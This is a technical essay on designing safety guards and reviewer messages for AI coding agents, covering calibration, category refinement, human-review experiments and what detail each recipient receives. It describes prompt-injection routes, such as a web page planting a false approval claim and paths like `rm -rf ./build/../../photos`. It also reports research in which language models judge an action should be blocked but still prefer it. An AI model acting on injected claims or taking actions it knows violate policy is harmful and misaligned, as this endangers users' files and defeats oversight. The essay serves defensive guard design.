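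The models that produced probabilities were useful for sorting verdicts. Between 33% and 44% of verdicts were wrong, depending on the guard. Faulkner and colleagues could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of the verdicts with an error rate of 15% by accepting only those with the highest probabilities. A pipeline could send the rest to a person or a stronger guard.

The probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, differing from the observed frequencies by about 21 percentage points on average even in the best case. If the next stage blocks above a 10% chance of harm, its developers should check the estimates on the cases it handles before applying that threshold to the 30% in the example above.

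The method also depends on how much of the input the second model receives. Some privacy rules keep the text even from automated systems, so the researchers replaced it with a fingerprint of 3,072 noisy bits. A small classifier improved accuracy for Granite Guardian by 14.4 percentage points when it used a detailed numerical representation of the text, but by only 0.9 points when it used the fingerprint. At an error limit of 10%, the fingerprint version could accept fewer than 2% of the verdicts from two of the guards and 14.4% from the third.

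### Finding the collapses that do harm

An organisation doesn't need to undo every collapse. It can use its past cases to find the expensive ones:

1. Group past cases by abstract action, using a log that holds the full records.
2. Look in each group for conflated cases. Accidents and user overrides are good places to start, but the search should include a random sample of blocked actions as well.
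3. Price each group by multiplying the frequency of the abstract action by the cost of the collapse per case.
4. Split the group with the highest price by adding the field that recovers the most of it.
5. Keep the conflated pair as a *regression test*, which runs again whenever someone changes the detector, the mapping or the policy.

Merging can cause the most total loss in a group other than the one with the most alarming examples. Suppose merging credential alerts causes a loss of 8.0 per case and 20 cases occur in every 1,000 actions, while merging destructive shell commands causes a loss of 5.0 per case and 100 cases occur. The total losses are 160 and 500, so the shell commands should come first.

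A field can also seem valuable by chance. Suppose every command in a group has an 8% chance of harm, so that splitting the group can't improve any decision at the 10% threshold. If an engineer divides 200 past cases by folder into ten sets of 20, on average about two sets will have a harm rate above 10%, and there is a 91% chance that at least one will. Blocking those folders would seem to save money on the old log but would raise costs afterwards. The engineer can avoid this mistake by choosing the field on one part of the log and estimating its value on another.

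For rules A and B, the search finds `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf ~/photos` under the same abstract action. Adding a yes-or-no field, "target inside the project", separates every match of rule A from every match of rule B. At the original mix, this reduces the mean cost per match from 7.8 to 2.8, which recovers the whole loss. For this decision, the next stage doesn't need the score, the path or the rule name.

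The guard has to work out the final path before the mapping can fill in the field correctly. The path in `rm -rf ./build/../../photos` begins inside Dana's project but leads to the photos, because each `..` moves up one folder. The field also needs a third value, "unknown", for commands such as `rm -rf "$VAR"`. Treating an unknown target as inside the project would conflate the two kinds of case again.

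The regression test can check that the two commands get different abstract actions, and that the guard allows the first command and stops the second. If only the guard check fails, the fault is in the policy. If both checks fail, the detector or the mapping no longer separates the commands.

An engineer can then repeat the search among the matches of rule A. Suppose 5% of them delete source files that have no other copy, and 30% of those deletions cause harm. Blocking only that 5% would reduce the mean cost over all matches from 2.8 to 1.9. This reduction of 0.9 is far smaller than the one from the first split. If the full record doesn't show whether another copy exists, the engineer would also have to improve the detector.

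Engineers who verify software and machines use a similar loop called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. They start with a coarse but sound model. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model *conservative*. A program searches the model for a path to an unsafe state. If the real system could follow that path, the engineers have found a fault. If it couldn't, the path is a false alarm, so they split the state that made it seem possible and search again. In the backup example, they would split "backup exists" into complete and incomplete backups.

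Splitting a category only where a counterexample requires it keeps the model small. In an example from Peper and colleagues, a vehicle is described by two coordinates and a heading, each divided into ten cells, which makes 1,000 abstract states. Halving the width of every cell would make 8,000, but splitting one abstract state in two makes 1,001. Adding "target inside the project" to all eight action types in a policy could likewise double its length to sixteen lines, while adding it only to destructive shell commands makes nine.

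Searching past cases gives weaker guarantees than verification does. Refining a conservative model only has to remove false alarms, but refining a guard's categories also has to uncover the dangers they can hide. Verification also checks every path in its model, whereas a log contains only what has already happened. Engineers can partly make up for the missing cases by writing their own test pairs, such as AgentTrust's `rm -rf ./node_modules` and `rm -rf /`, before an accident or attack exposes the problem.

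## How much detail to pass on, and to whom

Even if the full record is kept, there are good arguments for showing some recipients less of it. The argument with the most direct experimental support is that people may make worse decisions when they have more to interpret.

### When people do better with less

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, paid 149 loan specialists a bonus for each correct decision on simplified versions of real loan applications. An AI model had scored each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Depending on the condition, the specialists saw no score, the full score, or only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. With the 50% cut-off, they were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full score and 6 points more accurate than with no score. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full score.

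The other two cut-offs did worse than the 50% cut-off, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the gain. Correct approvals and correct denials earned the same bonus, so 50% is the right point to switch between approving and denying.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's result that a full record is never less useful than its collapsed version, because that result assumes an ideal decision-maker. The specialists who saw the score could have approved everyone above 50% and denied everyone else, but they didn't.

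An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose repayment and default are equally common. Of the applicants above the cut-off, half have a 60% chance of repaying and half have a 90% chance. The scores already reflect everything in the application, but a specialist reads it, gets a bad feeling, and treats that feeling as new evidence that halves the odds of repayment.

- If she sees 60%, she turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 0.75 to 1 and denies the loan. That is correct 40% of the time.
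- If she sees 90%, she turns 9 to 1 into 4.5 to 1 and approves. That is correct 90% of the time, so her average over the two groups is 65%.
- If she sees only "above 50%", she starts from the average of 75%, turns 3 to 1 into 1.5 to 1, and approves everyone. That is correct 75% of the time.

Merging the scores helps her because it groups cases she would get wrong with stronger ones she would get right. If her feeling were worse and divided the odds by five, she would still approve at 90%, but if told only "above 50%", she would deny everyone and be right only 25% of the time.

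More generally, let $h(x)$ be the share of correct decisions when people see a probability of $x$. If two messages, $x_1$ and $x_2$, make up shares $w$ and $1-w$ of a merged group, merging them changes accuracy by

$$h\bigl(w x_1 + (1-w)x_2\bigr) - \bigl[w\,h(x_1) + (1-w)\,h(x_2)\bigr].$$

For an ideal decision-maker this is never positive. For real people it can be, and only measurement can settle it.

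The loan specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so they could do no better than follow it. Radiologists often have such information, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists made a similar mistake, giving AI predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they already knew. The predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

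### When the full score does no harm

Hiding the probability brought no clear gain in a larger experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 2,000 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The researchers had calibrated the AI's probabilities. Each person judged eight statements under each of five arrangements.

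| What people saw | Who decided when the AI was confident | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---:|
| No AI probability | the person | 68.9% |
| One of three levels | the person | 72.5% |
| Full probability | the person | 72.3% |
| No AI probability | the AI | 74.7% |
| Full probability | the AI | 74.9% |

The difference between giving people three levels and giving them the full probability could easily be due to chance. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident raised accuracy more. In a preliminary round, people would have done better by copying the AI whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. They trusted their own information too much, though they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. When the AI was at 50% and could only guess, people were right 62% of the time.

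The researchers estimated $h$ from that round and found no merge that would improve accuracy. The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, which was nearly true. People without AI help did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. The result may not hold for other tasks. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which people made less effort with a precise AI signal and were more accurate with a less precise one.

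A score is worth showing to a reviewer only if it adds to what the reviewer already knows. Guo and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how much information an AI system adds beyond what people's decisions already reflect. In the fact-checking task, once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing reviewers its probability on the rest made almost no difference (74.9% against 74.7%).

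Where the line between two messages falls can also matter more than how many messages there are. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had 1,083 people each make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, and participants had enough information to work this out themselves.

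One algorithm recommended hiring applicants of a given type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. Another left the engineers out of this calculation because people didn't need help with them. The two gave different advice on only one of the five types, but people made 76.2% of decisions correctly with the first and 81.6% with the second, compared with 69.5% without advice. Nobody saw a probability, so the experiment can't show whether more detailed advice would have been better.

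A guard on a coding agent should probably tell a human reviewer what the command itself doesn't make obvious. For example, a reviewer who knows the command line can see that `rm -rf ./build/../../photos` deletes something, but may not notice that the target is outside the project.

None of these experiments closely resembles a safety review, because both answers were common and the two kinds of mistake counted equally. If blocking is worthwhile above a 10% chance of harm, as in the deletion example, a reviewer who sees only whether the score is above 50% can't identify the cases between 10% and 50%. A binary message for that reviewer should use a 10% cut-off.

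### Explanations that carry the input's own words

Another reason to hold back detail is that an attacker may have written it. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing the sentence "Dana has approved the removal of her old photos." A language model used as the detector might output, "This command deletes a photo folder, which Dana has approved." The next stage would then receive the attacker's claim as though it were the detector's finding.

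A rule identifier gives an attacker much less room to insert instructions. The attacker may be able to influence which identifier the detector reports, but can't add a sentence to it. One identifier from AgentTrust's list of 170 policy rules carries at most 7.4 bits. Scores and yes-or-no fields are similarly limited, though they can still be wrong if the input fools the detector.

Some fields that look fixed contain free text. A file path contains whatever names people have given their folders, and an attacker could name one `approved-by-dana`. The text matched by a rule has the same problem. Ordinary code can often convert these fields into safer ones, for example by working out the final path and passing on "target inside the project: no". If a reviewing model needs the original words, the guard can mark them as quoted input, although the model may still follow instructions in them.

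This is also why Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands. According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, it doesn't receive the agent's own commentary either. An agent misled by a web page may write a persuasive justification for its next step, and withholding the commentary keeps that justification from the classifier. Some risk remains because the agent can copy hostile text into a command, which the classifier has to read.

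A fixed field could restore some of the withheld detail, such as the target of `rm -rf "$VAR"`. Ordinary code could look up the variable's value and report only whether that path is inside the project. The classifier would then have the information it needs without receiving any text from the earlier output.

Free text can still be worth the risk. In the ToolSafe tests, the guard's full output protected the agent better than a safety rating alone. The benefit may have come from the extra judgements, which are fixed fields, rather than the written analysis. A team could repeat the comparison with only the judgements and drop the analysis if the results are as good.

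### The record inside and the message outside

A detailed refusal can help outsiders work out how a system's rules operate. This is a reason to shorten the message they receive, but the organisation can keep the full record internally.

The message sent outside the organisation can give the outcome, a broad reason, a way to appeal and a reference number. When someone appeals, staff can use the number to find the record, see whether rule A or rule B fired, and correct the decision if necessary. If the organisation stored only the outside message, staff would have no more information about the decision than the person appealing.

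An honest user who receives only "request refused" may not know whether to correct a typing error, ask for permission or give up. A broad reason such as "this would delete files outside your project" is often enough for the user to fix the problem, and it doesn't disclose the score, the cut-off or the pattern that matched.

### Detail that does not govern the choice

A model may have the right information and interpret it correctly, but still not act on it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models simulated workplace tasks in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action as "allow" or "block". In the other, it chose its next action from several tool calls. The main tests used actions that were technically possible but violated the stated policy.

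In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it. The same happened in 35 scenarios with Mistral-Small-3.2 and in all 60 with Gemma3-27B. The researchers measured preference by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the possible actions, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would take the action.

One possible explanation is that the model loses the information about safety when it switches from judging actions to choosing them. To test this, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, while the model was judging actions, then applied it while the model was choosing actions. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the probe ranked them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These results come from the best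 layer of each model, so they are somewhat optimistic, but much of the information was clearly still there.

The researchers then changed the model's internal activity directly. A change that pushed the model's judgement towards "block" affected its preferred action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally large change designed to influence that action. They made each change at only one position in the text, so the judgement may have more influence by other routes.

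Adding an explicit "block" cue to the prompt strongly shifted the preferred action in all three models. Passing on a clear verdict can therefore help even when the model could have reached the same verdict itself. But the model may not follow a verdict in its prompt, so program code should refuse to run any action that must not happen.

These results aren't a reason to discard the detail, since a model can't act on information it never receives. But they mean that testing whether a model recognises danger can't replace testing what it does next.

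### Choosing fields for each recipient

A message should include a field if a different value could change what the recipient does and there is reason to think the recipient will use it correctly. Other fields can stay in the record. If outsiders can influence a field in the message, it should be limited to a fixed set of values where possible. The table applies these rules to a blocked deletion.

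| Recipient | What it decides | What to pass on | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy code | allow, ask or block | action type, rule identifier, score, whether the check ran, whether the target is inside the project | written explanations |
| Reviewing model | whether the action is dangerous | the command, the user's own messages, the fixed fields | text from files and web pages; earlier verdicts, until it has reached its own |
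| Human reviewer | approve or refuse | the exact command, its final target, a short reason, whether the score is above the cut-off | the exact score, unless a test shows that it helps |
| Auditor | whether the detector, the mapping or the policy failed | the full record, including versions and who approved the action | only what privacy rules require |
| The agent itself | what to try next | the verdict, a reason from a fixed list, a permitted alternative | scores and cut-offs |
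| Outside user | whether to change the request or appeal | the outcome, a broad reason, a reference number, how to appeal | rule identifiers, scores, matched text |

Policy code comes closest to Blackwell's ideal decision-maker. It doesn't tire or underweight a score, so it can safely receive every fixed field, although it will use only those someone has written a rule for.

The agent is a harder case because it works inside the system but may be following an attacker's instructions. The ToolSafe results suggest that agents do better when they are told more than "Blocked by classifier". A fixed reason and a permitted next step, such as "ask the user to name the exact folder", would tell the agent how to proceed without describing the detector.

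The human reviewer's row depends most on local conditions, so it is worth testing. An organisation can randomly show some reviewers the exact score and others only whether it is above the cut-off, then compare their decisions on cases with known answers. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 74% correct takes about 2,000 decisions for each version, or more if decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike.

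But if 1% of real commands are harmful, 2,000 decisions will include only about 20 harmful commands, too few to compare how often reviewers miss them. The organisation can add prepared harmful cases, but it should keep them fairly rare, because reviewers may be more alert than in ordinary work if half the cases they see are harmful.
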